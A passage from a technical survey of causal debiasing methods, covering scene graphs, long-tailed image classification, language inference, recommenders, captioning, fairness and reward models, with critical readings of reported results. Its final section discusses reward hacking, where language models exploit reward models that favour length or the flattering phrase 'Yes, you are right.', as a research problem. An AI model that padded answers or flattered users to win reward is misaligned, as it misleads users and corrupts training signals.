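TDE lowered ordinary recall, which counts every annotated relation equally and so depends mostly on the common ones. Tang and colleagues had set that measure aside because it favours models that do well on "on" even if they fail completely on "parked on". They found that most of the relations the untreated model got right and TDE got "wrong" were common ones that TDE had replaced with something more specific, such as "standing on" for "on". If a dog is standing on a surface, both descriptions are true and the fall in recall is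 not a real loss. Recall counts these replacements as errors whether or not the more specific relation is true.

Sun, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation via Two-stage Causal Modeling*, object that common relations make up much of any real scene, and that many methods raise mean recall at the expense of these relations. In a rough calculation with 50 relations, "on" has a weight of 2% in mean recall, although it makes up 34.8% of the labels. A method that lost 30 points of recall on "on" and gained 30 on "carrying" would leave mean recall unchanged while lowering ordinary recall by about ten points. Sun and colleagues therefore also report the average of the two measures, which reveals this trade-off, although the equal weighting is arbitrary.

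A model can also raise its mean recall without making better use of the picture, by correcting for how common each relation is. Suppose "on" accounts for 90% of training labels and "standing on" for 10%, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for some picture. Dividing each probability by the relation's frequency gives 0.89 for "on" and 2.0 for "standing on", so the corrected model picks "standing on". This is the right choice for a test that counts the two relations equally, as if they were equally common. Where "on" really is nine times as common, it is wrong for 80% of such pictures. On a logarithmic scale, the division subtracts a fixed number for each relation, which is close to what TDE did.

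### Common and rare image classes

Tang, Huang and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad*, applied the idea to image classification with very uneven training data. Their main dataset, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each, and a test set with the same number of images per class.

The researchers trace the preference for common classes to momentum, which is part of the usual training procedure. Each update to the model's weights follows a running total of gradients, v_t = μ·v_{t−1} + g_t, where g_t is the current gradient and μ is often 0.9. When most images belong to a few classes, those classes dominate the total. According to the paper, this pulls the features of every image towards a "head direction" d, which the researchers estimate from a running average of the features during training. In their causal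 graph, momentum influences both the features and how far they lean along d. This lean is the mediator, and the direct path carries the rest of the features.

Leaving out constants that don't affect the ranking, and the division of features into groups, the corrected score for class i is

[w_i · x/‖x‖ − α · cos(x, d) · (w_i · d)] / (‖w_i‖ + γ)

where x is the image's feature vector, w_i is the classifier's weight vector for the class, d has length 1 and γ is a small constant. The first term is the ordinary score. The second is the score from the part of x that lies along d, multiplied by a strength α.

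With α = 1, this is the TDE, which deletes the part of the features along d. For ImageNet-LT, Tang and colleagues set α to 3, which subtracts that part three times. Suppose a picture of a pig gets 0.3 for "pig" and 0.1 for "warthog" from the part along d, and 0.5 and 0.4 from everything else. (The example ignores the division by the weights' length.) With α = 1, "pig" still leads, 0.5 to 0.4. With α = 3, the scores are −0.1 and 0.2, so the model labels the picture "warthog". The researchers chose α on a validation set whose classes were equally common, like those in the test set, so they could tune it to the known change in class frequencies.

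| Method | Classes with over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 66.1% | 38.4% | 8.9% | 45.0% |
| Modified training, no subtraction | 67.9% | 42.7% | 14.7% | 48.6% |
| Modified training, subtraction | 62.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 51.8% |
| Rescaled class weights | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |

The modified training, which normalises the features and weights, improved accuracy in every group. Subtraction then lowered accuracy on common classes by 5.2 points and raised it on rare ones by 16.9. The last row shows an earlier, much simpler method. Classes with more training images tend to have longer weight vectors, so this method divides each class's weights by a power of their length. It raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 44.4% to 49.4%, a larger gain than the 3.2 points from subtraction, though it started from a weaker model.

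The trade-off between rare and frequent classes was better on LVIS, a dataset for detecting and outlining objects. Average precision, the standard score for this task, rose from 11.4 to 22.1 for rare classes and fell only from 30.9 to 30.3 for frequent ones. Tang and colleagues had to exempt "background", the label for regions without any object of interest, from the subtraction to get this result. Background is the most common class, and its advantage is legitimate. The overall score was 28.4 with the exemption and 23.4 without it, compared with 25.7 for the model without subtraction. The causal graph does not distinguish background from other frequent classes, so the researchers had to add the exemption themselves.

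The evidence that momentum is the cause is weak. Tang and colleagues illustrate the idea with 99 examples of one class with gradient (1, 1) and one example of another with gradient (−1, 1). The average is (0.98, 1), close to the first class's gradient. But training without momentum on the same 100 examples would drift in the same direction, so the illustration shows the effect of uneven data rather than momentum. They also varied the momentum parameter μ and found that it affected accuracy on rare classes more than on common ones, which is some evidence that momentum plays a part. The subtraction is the same whether or not momentum is the cause, because it uses only the direction of the average feature.

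They also argue that their TDE improves on methods that retrain the classifier on balanced data, which they interpret as computing an NDE. They point out that mistaking a warthog for a pig is better than mistaking it for a car, and TDE keeps the resemblance to a pig as a baseline. But their formula adds the two parts of the features, so the TDE and the NDE are equal when α = 1. Any advantage over retraining must come from something else, such as the modified training or the larger α.

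### Annotators' habits in text

In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentences in MNLI, a widely used dataset, and often reused words from the first sentence when writing one that it implied. Models trained on MNLI therefore learned to predict "implied" whenever the words overlap. Given "The nurse near the singer walked", such a model wrongly predicts that "The singer walked" is implied. The HANS test set contains pairs like this one, mixed with pairs in which the first sentence does imply the second.

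Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, treat the annotator's habit as the cause and the text as the mediator. A small model that sees only features such as the share of overlapping words represents the direct path from habit to answer, while the language model BERT reads the full text. One of their two corrections is CF-VQA's rule, which fuses the two models' scores and ranks answers by TIE. The other treats the model itself as the treatment. It asks how the prediction changes when BERT replaces the small model, and ranks answers by

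BERT's score − c × the small model's score

where c is chosen on ordinary validation data. They call this a total effect, but it compares two different models on one input, whereas the total effect defined earlier compares one model's outputs on two inputs.

They also tested fact checking, with FEVER as the ordinary dataset and FEVER Symmetric as the one on which superficial clues mislead. Accuracies are averages over five training runs:

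| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.83% | 65.55% | 86.25% | 57.41% |
| BERT, TIE | 84.82% | 66.66% | 86.46% | 57.82% |
| BERT, model as treatment | 84.78% | 68.08% | 86.47% | 58.02% |
| Joint training | 84.21% | 69.86% | 85.45% | 60.92% |
| Joint training, model as treatment | 83.94% | 72.24% | 84.98% | 61.70% |

"Joint training" multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, so that BERT learns less from examples the small model already gets right, and then discards the small model. It gained 4.3 points on HANS and 3.5 on FEVER Symmetric. Subtraction on its own gained at most 2.5 and 0.6, but it barely lowered accuracy on the ordinary tests and didn't require retraining BERT. The drop on ordinary tests was sometimes larger. For a model trained to be less confident on easy examples, treating the model as the treatment raised accuracy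 on FEVER Symmetric from 60.08% to 61.59% but lowered it on FEVER from 86.38% to 80.74%.

The gains on HANS are also smaller than they look. HANS has two equally common answers, so guessing scores 50%. In the category with the nurse example, where the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, untreated BERT correctly identified 10.6% of the sentences that are not implied. Joint training raised this to 13.8%, and subtraction to 19.8%. Even the best combination therefore misclassified about four in five of these sentences.

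Subtraction could hardly have done more, given the small model's few features. In each HANS pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first, so those features are nearly the same for all examples in a category, and the small model scores the traps and the valid inferences almost equally. Subtracting its scores makes "implied" less likely by about the same amount for every example. This improves BERT's threshold but adds no information about which inferences are valid.

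Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also used mediation analysis to measure how strongly the habit still favoured the biased answer through the text. In one category, TIE reduced this effect for the jointly trained model from 0.226 to 0.018, but accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 69.9%. Using the model itself as the treatment left a larger effect, 0.045, but accuracy was higher, at 72.0%. They explain that fusing the scores lowers the measure by making predictions less confident, and warn that this could be exploited to make a biased model look unbiased.

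In *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, Tian, Cao and colleagues (2022) adjust for a hidden common cause of the wording and the label during training, then subtract the direct effect of the bias at test time. They report better results than earlier methods on bias-sensitive tests of inference and fact checking, with no loss on ordinary tests. This comparison doesn't show how much the subtraction contributed, because the method also changes training.

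Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022) raise another criticism in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, which concerns models that decide whether a text is for or against something. They argue that most methods that exclude a bias branch at test time fail to separate useful features from biased ones. The small model in the HANS experiments illustrates the problem, since overlapping words are often good evidence that one sentence implies another.

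### Popular items and attractive titles

Recommender systems learn from what people clicked, and people click on things they have heard of. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, drew a graph with two paths from an item to its score. The longer one runs through the match between the item and the user's tastes, and the direct one carries the item's popularity. A third path runs from the user, because some people click on more things than others. Their method, MACR, trains a branch for each path and multiplies the results:

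score = k · σ(i) · σ(u)

where k is the match, i the item's score and u the user's score. At test time, it subtracts the same product with a constant c in place of the match, which gives

corrected score = (k − c) · σ(i) · σ(u)

This has the same form as TIE for RUBi, with popularity in place of the question. The user's factor is the same for every item, so it can't change the order of that user's recommendations at test time.

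An ordinary test set would contain mostly popular items and so favour models that over-recommend them. Wei and colleagues therefore drew 10% of the interactions for testing so that all items were about equally represented, and another 10% for validation, leaving the rest as skewed training data. They measured the hit rate, which is how often at least one of a user's test items appeared among 20 recommendations. When applied to matrix factorisation, a standard method, MACR raised the hit rate from 11.1% to 14.0% on the news dataset Adressa, and from 2.0% to 11.2% on Globo, a news dataset with very skewed popularity. A simpler correction, which learns one bias number per item in training and drops it at test time, reached only 11.3% on Adressa and 2.1% on Globo.

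As with RUBi's gate, popularity lowers an item's corrected score whenever the match k is below c. Suppose c is 29, which was about the best value on Adressa for LightGCN, a stronger model. A popular item with a match of 20 and a popularity factor of 0.9 gets −8.1, while an obscure one with a match of 10 and a factor of 0.3 gets −5.7, so the obscure item ranks higher even though it suits the user half as well. How often such reversals occurred depends on the size of the trained match scores, but they would improve the score on a test with evenly represented items.

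On Adressa, MACR recommended popular items less often, yet recall rose most for the most popular group, so the remaining recommendations must have gone to better-suited users. A plain penalty on popularity would probably lower recall for that group, which suggests that MACR did more than demote popular items. However, the direct path may carry more than bias. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that quality also leads to clicks and that their graph leaves it out, so an item's branch may learn that the item is good as well as that it is well known.

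*Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar rule to clickbait. The direct path runs from what users see before clicking, such as a title or caption, to the predicted click. The indirect path runs through the whole item, including its content. The model multiplies the score for the whole item by a factor for the title. The correction subtracts the same product, but with the user's average item score in place of the item's own score.

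Wang and colleagues' test is better suited to the problem because it uses a record of what people wanted. They trained on all clicks but tested only on clicks that satisfied the user. On a dataset of TikTok videos, this meant the user finished the video, gave it a thumbs-up or saved it. On Adressa, it meant the user spent more than 30 seconds on the article. For over 60% of the TikTok videos, fewer than half of the clicks satisfied the user. Wang and colleagues admit that some bias remains, since an item with a dull title needs a click before it can enter the test set.

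They also report the model's results before subtraction, which separates the two sources of the gain. The measure is recall among 20 recommendations:

| Method | TikTok | Adressa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.35% | 16.12% |
| Titles left out | 6.28% | 15.73% |
| Training with a title branch, no subtraction | 6.65% | 16.98% |
| Training with a title branch, subtraction | 6.83% | 17.12% |

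Most of the improvement came from training with the extra branch, before any subtraction, as with CF-VQA's better-behaved design. This training produced 0.30 of the 0.48 points gained on TikTok and 0.86 of the 1.00 on Adressa. Leaving titles out entirely made results worse, which supports the claim that titles also contain useful information.

This subtraction can also leave the shortcut in place, as it did in the RUBi example. After the correction, an attractive title still helps any item that scores above the user's average, as recommended items usually do.

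### Subtraction compared with frequency adjustment

If the subtracted term is often close to a fixed number per class, researchers could instead count how often each class occurs and adjust for that. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches for scene graphs, with the same underlying model and mean recall as the measure:

| Method | Objects given | Outlines given | Objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
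| Untreated | 16.8% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| TDE | 29.1% | 14.9% | 9.8% |
| Finished model's scores adjusted by label frequency | 16.7% | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| Training loss adjusted by label frequency | 35.3% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Scores adjusted by frequencies estimated during training | 28.8% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

Adjusting the finished model's scores by simple label counts did not help, while TDE clearly did. Using the same counts in the training loss worked much better than TDE. Sun and colleagues cite earlier theory that the two uses of label counts should be equivalent, so the gap between 16.7% and 35.3% is unexpected. One possible reason is that annotators leave many relations unlabelled, so the counts reflect what annotators chose to label as well as what the pictures contain. The result in the last row fits this explanation. That method assumes that labels are missing, estimates the label frequencies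 during training, and then adjusts the scores much as the simple counts do. It matched TDE when the objects were given and did better on the harder tasks.

Simple label counts failed even though TDE, by the earlier calculation, is also close to a list of fixed offsets. The difference is that label counts come from the dataset, whereas TDE's offsets come from the trained model's scores for average features, which measure the preference the model actually acquired. This is a practical advantage of a counterfactual run, which also needs no access to the training labels. The advantage doesn't depend on the mediator or the choice between TDE and TE. Measuring the preference doesn't determine how much to subtract, so the researchers tuned that strength on validation data in the image and recommendation experiments.

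Sun and colleagues' method is described in causal terms but includes no counterfactual run. It changes the training loss to separate similar relations such as "carrying" and "holding", then multiplies the model's highest scores by factors learned from the training data. When the objects are given, it reaches a mean recall of 40.9%.

Liu and colleagues went further in 2025. Their causal graph describes how the dataset became uneven rather than how signals travel through the model. How common each object is affects which objects appear together, then which pairs annotators label, and finally which relations they record. A small network takes these four distributions and produces a separate adjustment for each combination of subject, relation and object, so "man wearing shirt" and "dog wearing shirt" can receive different corrections. With 150 kinds of object and 50 relations, there can be over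 a million adjustments instead of 50. To cover pairs that never occur in training, they add rules based on similarity, for example that if a girl can sit on a chair, so can a boy. They report the best mean recall to date and large gains on unseen combinations.

This work has returned to adjusting scores by frequency, now using the causal graph to decide which frequencies matter. This is possible because Visual Genome has a fixed list of relations and labels, so anyone can count how often each occurs. Large vision-language models produce free text, and their training data is too large and varied for such counts, so running the model on a counterfactual input remains one of the few ways to estimate its bias toward certain outputs.

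## Training experiments that put a direct effect into the loss

Subtracting an effect at test time leaves the model unchanged. A researcher can instead add the effect to the training loss so that the model learns to rely more on the intended path. In image captioning, that is the direct path from the picture to the next word, so the obvious aim is a large natural direct effect (NDE).

### Two losses for captioning

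Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *See or Guess*, put a direct effect into the loss for three captioning models. When they blacked out a bicycle in one photograph, the model BLIP described a man sitting on a bench by a river. They suspect that the model guesses one from the other because men and rivers often appear together in the training captions.

The experiments used photographs from Flickr30k Entities and MSCOCO, in which people had marked the region that each phrase of a caption describes. In a photograph of a man training a black poodle, the researchers blacked out the poodle and used the masked picture as the reference input. After ordinary training, the model captioned this picture "A man in a yellow shirt is stretching in a field." This caption is the mediator's reference value.

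Let w be a word from the hidden phrase, such as "poodle", and p the model's probability for it. The two effects are

TE = log p(w | real picture, human caption so far) − average of log p(w | masked picture, model's caption so far)

NDE = average of [log p(w | real picture, model's caption so far) − log p(w | masked picture, model's caption so far)]

The averages cover every position in the model's caption, because "poodle" has no particular place in it. Each loss is the effect with its sign reversed, summed over the words of the phrase. Training then minimises

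α · ordinary loss + (1 − α) · effect loss

The ordinary loss already includes the first term of TE, since it trains the model to continue the human caption correctly. The new term is the one for the masked picture, and it lowers the probability of naming something that isn't visible. Both effects contain this term, so the two losses differ only in what they compare it with.

The NDE measures the picture's contribution better than this version of TE does. If a model ignored pictures completely, this TE could still be large, because the model might give "poodle" a much higher probability after "training a black" than after "A man in a". The NDE would be exactly zero, because the same words precede "poodle" in both terms of the subtraction.

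### Why a direct effect is hard to maximise

The difficulties follow from these formulas, although Cao and colleagues don't discuss them. The mixed term of the NDE combines the real picture with words written for the masked one, and it has no labelled answer. Nobody has recorded what should follow "A man in a yellow shirt is stretching in a" when the photograph shows him training a poodle. The loss simply raises the probability of "poodle" at every position, including after "A man in a", where it would make nonsense. The input is also unusual, because in ordinary training the words and the picture agree. (This may be useful practice, since a model that has just written a wrong word is in a similar position.)

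A more serious problem is that a difference can grow because its second term gets worse. Suppose the model gives "poodle" a probability of 0.5 with the real picture and 0.05 with the masked one. The difference between the natural logarithms is 2.3. Raising the first probability to 1 would add only 0.7. Lowering the second from 0.05 to 0.0005 would add 4.6, although it would hardly change what the model writes. Even if the first probability also fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss would improve, because the difference would still rise to 6.2.

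A log probability can't rise above zero but has no lower limit, so the loss has no minimum, and beyond a certain point it can improve only by lowering the word's probability on the masked picture. The gradients also favor this. The slope of log p with respect to the word's logit is 1 − p, which shrinks to zero as the probability of "poodle" on the real picture approaches 1. On the masked picture, the slope approaches its maximum of 1 as the probability falls, so training keeps pushing the logit down. The ordinary loss does little to oppose this because it uses no masked pictures. A loss based on probabilities instead of their logarithms would avoid the problem, as would one that stopped rewarding the difference above some margin.

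The mediator M(x*), the caption the model would write for the masked picture, also changes as the model learns. Writing new captions at every step would be slow, and the training target would keep changing with the model. Cao and colleagues instead wrote the captions once, with the initial model. This keeps the target fixed, but the stored captions soon differ from those the trained model would write. Training then increases a controlled direct effect at a fixed text, which may differ from the NDE of the finished model.

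Cao and colleagues limited the effect's influence on training by giving it very little weight in the loss. For BLIP on Flickr30k, they set α to 0.991, leaving 0.009 for the effect, and ran this stage of training for two epochs (passes through the data).

### Fewer guesses about masked objects

The main measure is the share of captions for masked pictures that name the hidden phrase:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | TE loss | NDE loss |
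|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, Flickr30k | 20.45% | 19.78% | 19.64% |
| ClipCap, MSCOCO | 64.05% | 63.58% | 63.04% |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 12.14% | 10.23% | 9.53% |
| BLIP, MSCOCO | 33.70% | 31.10% | 30.43% |
| BLIP2, Flickr30k | 8.01% | 7.61% | 7.51% |
| BLIP2, MSCOCO | 30.28% | 29.60% | 29.26% |

Both losses helped in every row, and the NDE loss always helped more. But the gains are modest, and only BLIP improved by more than about one point. An earlier method, which hides object names in the training text and has the model fill them in, reached 10.11% with BLIP on Flickr30k, slightly better than the TE loss, but it made ClipCap worse, at 25.37%. Captions of unmasked pictures stayed as close to human ones as before. On CIDEr, a standard measure of this closeness, BLIP scored 95.40 on Flickr30k before the extra training, 95.40 after it with the TE loss and 95.45 with the NDE loss.

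The effect terms may not have caused the gains. For ClipCap on Flickr30k, the weight on the effect was apparently 0.001 for TE and 0.00000001 for NDE, yet the TE version improved by 0.67 points and the NDE version by 0.81. The NDE term can hardly have influenced training with so small a weight, so the two extra epochs of ordinary training, or chance, seem likelier explanations. Cao and colleagues report no comparison with a model that received the same extra epochs without the effect. They did vary the weight for BLIP2, and hidden objects appeared in more captions as the weight on the effect shrank, which is better evidence that the losses affect the captions.

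The black rectangles used for masking don't appear in ordinary photographs, so a model could also learn to say less when one is present. To check this, the researchers used pictures in which objects were replaced by an image generator rather than masked. BLIP2 named the missing object in 8.17% of captions, compared with 7.92% after training with the TE loss and 7.87% with the NDE loss. These drops are small but proportionally about as large as those on masked MSCOCO pictures, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the rectangles.

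Another experiment tested a known bias. The researchers selected training captions so that those mentioning men outnumbered those mentioning women by about five to one, and roughly reversed the ratio for testing. Of 2,034 test captions about women, this is how often BLIP called the woman a man:

| Training | Unmasked picture | Masked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.91% (283) | 38.25% (778) |
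| TE loss | 13.96% (284) | 34.12% (694) |
| NDE loss | 13.27% (270) | 34.27% (697) |

On masked pictures, errors fell by about four points. On unmasked pictures, where the model had the evidence it needed, the TE loss added one error and the NDE loss removed 13. Even the drop on masked pictures may not mean the model is less biased. Both losses train it not to mention what it can't see, and a caption that mentions no person can't get the person's sex wrong. In one published example, "A man is standing next to a bicycle" became "A bicycle leaning against a wall". The model may still guess "man" as readily as before in the captions that mention someone.

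### Keeping the total effect and shrinking the rest

The definitions suggest a less direct route. Rearranging the three-way split gives

NDE = TE − PIE − MIE

If training keeps the total effect high and makes the PIE and MIE small, the NDE has to be large. In the camel captioning example, "camel" had a total effect of 3.5, made up of an NDE of 1.5, a PIE of 1.0 and an MIE of 1.0. If the PIE and MIE fell to zero while the total stayed at 3.5, the NDE would rise to 3.5.

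The ordinary loss can usually keep the total effect high. If every example has the same reference, such as a blank picture with no words, the model gives that reference the same scores each time. Those scores can't favour the right answer for every example, so an accurate model must, on average, score right answers much higher on real inputs than on the reference. This argument is weaker when the reference is a masked photograph, because the rest of the scene may still suggest the poodle.

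PIE and MIE add up to the total indirect effect, Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)). The mixed term is still there, but it now has a target: the output for the real input, which the ordinary loss trains on labelled answers. Squaring the difference gives a penalty with a minimum at zero, so the model can't keep lowering it indefinitely by getting worse on the reference. A version that takes less computation penalises PIE alone, using a blank picture with the human caption so far. This leaves the interaction in place, so it maximises the total direct effect.

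Either version can remove too much. A caption model uses the words it has already written for grammar as well as for guesses about horses, so with no indirect effect it would produce words in no sensible order. A penalty on the whole path suits tasks where the mediator carries no useful information.

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) uses this approach for models that predict a number from an image. It treats the true label as the cause and the model's prediction as the outcome, with the image in between. Suppose a model estimates which way a face is turned, and the lighting in the training photographs happens to vary with the pose. The direct path runs from the pose through the face's appearance to the prediction. Indirect paths run through properties that the label affects, while spurious paths run through properties that are only associated with the label, such as the lighting.

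Their starting point is the total variation (TV), which is how much the predictions differ between examples with one label and examples with another. With the signs arranged so that the parts add, it splits into

TV = NDE + TIE + spurious effect

An accurate model has a large total variation, so training on the ordinary loss increases total variation through any path that improves accuracy. Kavak and colleagues prove that the last two terms are zero if the prediction is independent of the unwanted properties among examples with the same label. The direct effect is then also the same at every value of those properties. They therefore add to the ordinary loss a penalty for departures from this independence. The ordinary loss is essential because a model that always gave the same prediction would satisfy the independence condition.

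The penalty uses conditional distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only under conditional independence. It measures whether, among faces with similar poses, pairs that differ more in lighting also differ more in their predictions. The method requires a record of the lighting for every training example, so it can't remove a shortcut that nobody recorded. It doesn't require counterfactual photographs or mixed runs.

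In tests on faces and simple shapes, DISCO performed about as well as two existing independence penalties, HSCIC and CIRCE. On simulated three-dimensional objects with five unwanted properties, it did slightly better than HSCIC and clearly better than CIRCE. Its computation grows with b³ for a batch of b examples, compared with b² for the other two, but its estimate of dependence has one setting to tune, while theirs have three.

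### Removing an unfair direct effect

In fairness problems, the direct path is usually the one to remove, as in Pearl's hiring case. Driving an effect to zero is easier for an optimiser than making one as large as possible, because only the first has a definite target.

Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness*, penalise the controlled direct effect of a trait such as sex. They call a model fair if it doesn't learn the difference in outcome between men and women with the same relevant characteristics. If that difference is zero for every set of characteristics, the NDE is also zero, because it averages these differences. The reverse doesn't hold, because positive and negative differences can cancel.

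Their models don't receive a person's sex, but they can infer it from other variables. The researchers therefore estimate a propensity score b for each person, the probability that someone with those characteristics belongs to the favoured group. Suppose the outcome in the data is

α₀ + α₁b + β₀Z

where Z is 1 for men and 0 for women, and β₀ is the direct effect. A model that can't see Z will in effect replace it with its best guess, b, so its predictions rise with b at a rate of α₁ + β₀. If α₁ is 0.3 and β₀ is 0.2, the rate is 0.5. The penalty squares the excess over the fair rate of 0.3 and so pulls the model back towards it. Another term penalises any remaining difference between men and women with the same score.

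With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy on US census data from 0.85 to 0.83. It also narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income, from 0.10 to 0.06. On a private set of credit records, with age as the protected trait, precision fell from 0.96 to 0.89 and the gap from 0.28 to 0.09. Logistic regression, a simpler model, barely changed on the credit records, where its gap started at only 0.05.

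These gaps include indirect effects, so they don't show how much of the direct effect remained. An experiment on artificial data is more informative because the researchers wrote the equations that generated it. As the penalty increased, the model's weights on variables that only indicated group membership shrank towards zero, and the true causes of the outcome ended up with equal weights, as in the equations. For strong penalties, Di Stefano and colleagues found it helpful to train with a weak penalty until the model settled and then raise it slowly.

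Their method depends on a short list of meaningful variables, which an X-ray doesn't provide. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, consider a model that diagnoses pneumonia. Sex may affect the diagnosis legitimately, if the disease is more common in one sex, or illegitimately, if the model reacts to the shape of the body. Silvia Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness would remove only the illegitimate path. Write S for sex, with values s⁺ and s⁻, Y for the true condition, X for the image and Ŷ for the prediction. The effect to remove is then

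The direct effect (DE) is Σ P(Ŷ | X) · [P(X | Y, s⁺) − P(X | Y, s⁻)] · P(Y | s⁻), where the sum is over X and Y.

Computing the bracket would take far too much data, because it requires estimating the probability of every possible X-ray for each sex and condition. But if the image carries no information about sex once the condition is known, the bracket is zero and so is the direct effect. Tian and colleagues therefore train one network to alter the image slightly and another to predict the patient's sex from the altered image and the true condition. The first network learns to make that prediction fail while preserving the diagnosis.

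They also tested the method on artificial data for which they could calculate the true effects:

| Method | Direct effect (target 0) | Indirect effect (true value 0.182) |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.284 | 0.182 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| SPARC | 0.027 | 0.171 |

Adversarial debiasing, an older method, trains the model so that a second network can't predict sex from its output. It removed most of the direct effect but also two-thirds of the legitimate indirect effect. SPARC removed slightly more of the direct effect and kept nearly all of the indirect effect. This comparison is unusually good evidence because it measures the effects themselves instead of accuracy on a shifted test set.

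The evidence from real X-rays is less direct. On one large collection, accuracy fell from 85.46% to 84.26%, while the information that a prediction gave about sex, once the true diagnosis was known, fell by almost 80%. Tian and colleagues prove that their condition makes both the direct effect and this measure zero, but it doesn't follow that a low value of the measure means a low direct effect. They acknowledge that the condition is also stricter than necessary, because it removes signs of sex that the model would never have used for diagnosis.

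### Training a bias-only branch to fail

CF-VQA trains its question-only branch to succeed, so that it absorbs the shortcut. *CausalDisenSeg* (Liu, Zou and Hong, 2026) does the opposite. Its model outlines brain tumours using up to four types of MRI scan, some of which may be missing for a given patient. The shortcut is the appearance specific to one type of scan, such as the brightness of swollen tissue, which doesn't help when that scan is missing.

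One part of the model extracts anatomy and another extracts style (contrast, texture and noise). A small branch predicts the tumour's outline from style alone. A "confusion" loss trains this branch to give every class the same probability, and a "discrepancy" loss trains it to highlight regions away from the tumour. After training, the researchers discard the branch and use only the anatomical path.

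Liu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and measured the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, averaged over 15 combinations of available scans. The basic model scored 76.27. Separating anatomy from style and training the main path to locate the tumour raised the score to 82.21. Adding the confusion loss raised it to 83.42, and adding the discrepancy loss raised it to 84.49. These two losses, which they describe as removing the natural direct effect (NDE), therefore account for 2.3 of the 8.2 points gained.

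It isn't clear that these points come from a smaller direct effect, and Liu and colleagues report no value for that effect. The final outline never uses the style branch's output, so the direct effect along that branch is zero whether or not the branch fails. Any style that matters must reach the answer through the main path. The branch can also fail while the style features stay as informative as before, because the confusion loss, as written, trains the branch itself to give equal probabilities, which it can do by ignoring its input. SPARC avoids this because its second network is trained to do its task as well as it can. The better outlines are still useful to a hospital with missing scans, but the improvement could come from how the extra losses change the features the main path uses.

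### When nobody can write the counterfactual

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores responses roughly as a human judge would. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have chosen the better one. Because people often choose longer responses, the reward model may learn to reward length for its own sake, and the language model then learns to write responses that are longer than necessary.

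The counterfactual here would be the same response at a different length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that such a response is very hard to produce, because cutting a response from length 100 to length 50 nearly always changes what it tells the reader. In their causal graph, a reward that wouldn't change if only the length changed must also be statistically independent of length. They use this independence condition instead because they can check it without a counterfactual response.

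The method sorts responses into bins by length and compares the distribution of rewards in every pair of bins. The penalty is the sum of the differences, each measured by maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic is the largest difference between two distributions in the average value of any function from a large family.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that length can affect the reward even when the two are statistically independent. Suppose a reward model adds a point for long answers and deducts one for short answers on half of all prompts, and does the reverse on the other half. Long and short answers then have the same distribution of rewards, so the penalty is zero, but changing an answer's length would still change its reward on every prompt.

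Requiring rewards to be independent of a shortcut can also penalize a good reward model. Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of their training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. A perfect reward model that gave 1 to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one would average 0.8 for responses with the phrase and 0.2 for those without. The plain penalty would treat this gap as bias. The researchers therefore also tried a conditional version, which compares rewards separately among chosen and among rejected responses. The perfect model has no gap within either group. This version resembles the conditions in DISCO and SPARC, which also compare only examples with the same label.

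They trained Llama-3 8B with each reward model and drew 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The plain penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%. The effect is large, but the case is easy because writing the counterfactual only requires deleting the phrase. The user's suggested answer was also correct in every prompt, so the phrase was always true, and the test doesn't show whether the model would stop agreeing with users who are wrong.

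Wang and colleagues report a better trade-off for length than a simple length penalty gives, based on comparisons with the model before reward training. Stronger versions of their penalty also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. That is the intended direction, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether the correction was the right size.

Their tests on reviews show that a penalty of this kind can reduce bias while making the model less accurate. They altered three sets of reviews so that positive ones always mentioned a certain topic, then measured how much the topic still biased the model's predictions. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty cut the bias for "price" from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy on reviews that mention price from 71.47% to 99.04%. On film reviews, it cut the bias for "music" from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy on reviews that mention music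 fell from 73.98% to 55.73%. That is close to guessing between "positive" and "negative", and a model that is close to guessing can't be strongly biased by any topic. The plain penalty left more bias for "music", 9.52, but raised accuracy on the same reviews to 88.35%.

All these penalties require someone to identify the shortcut first. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method intended to avoid this requirement. It splits the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. The paper reports more accurate rewards on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and flattery.

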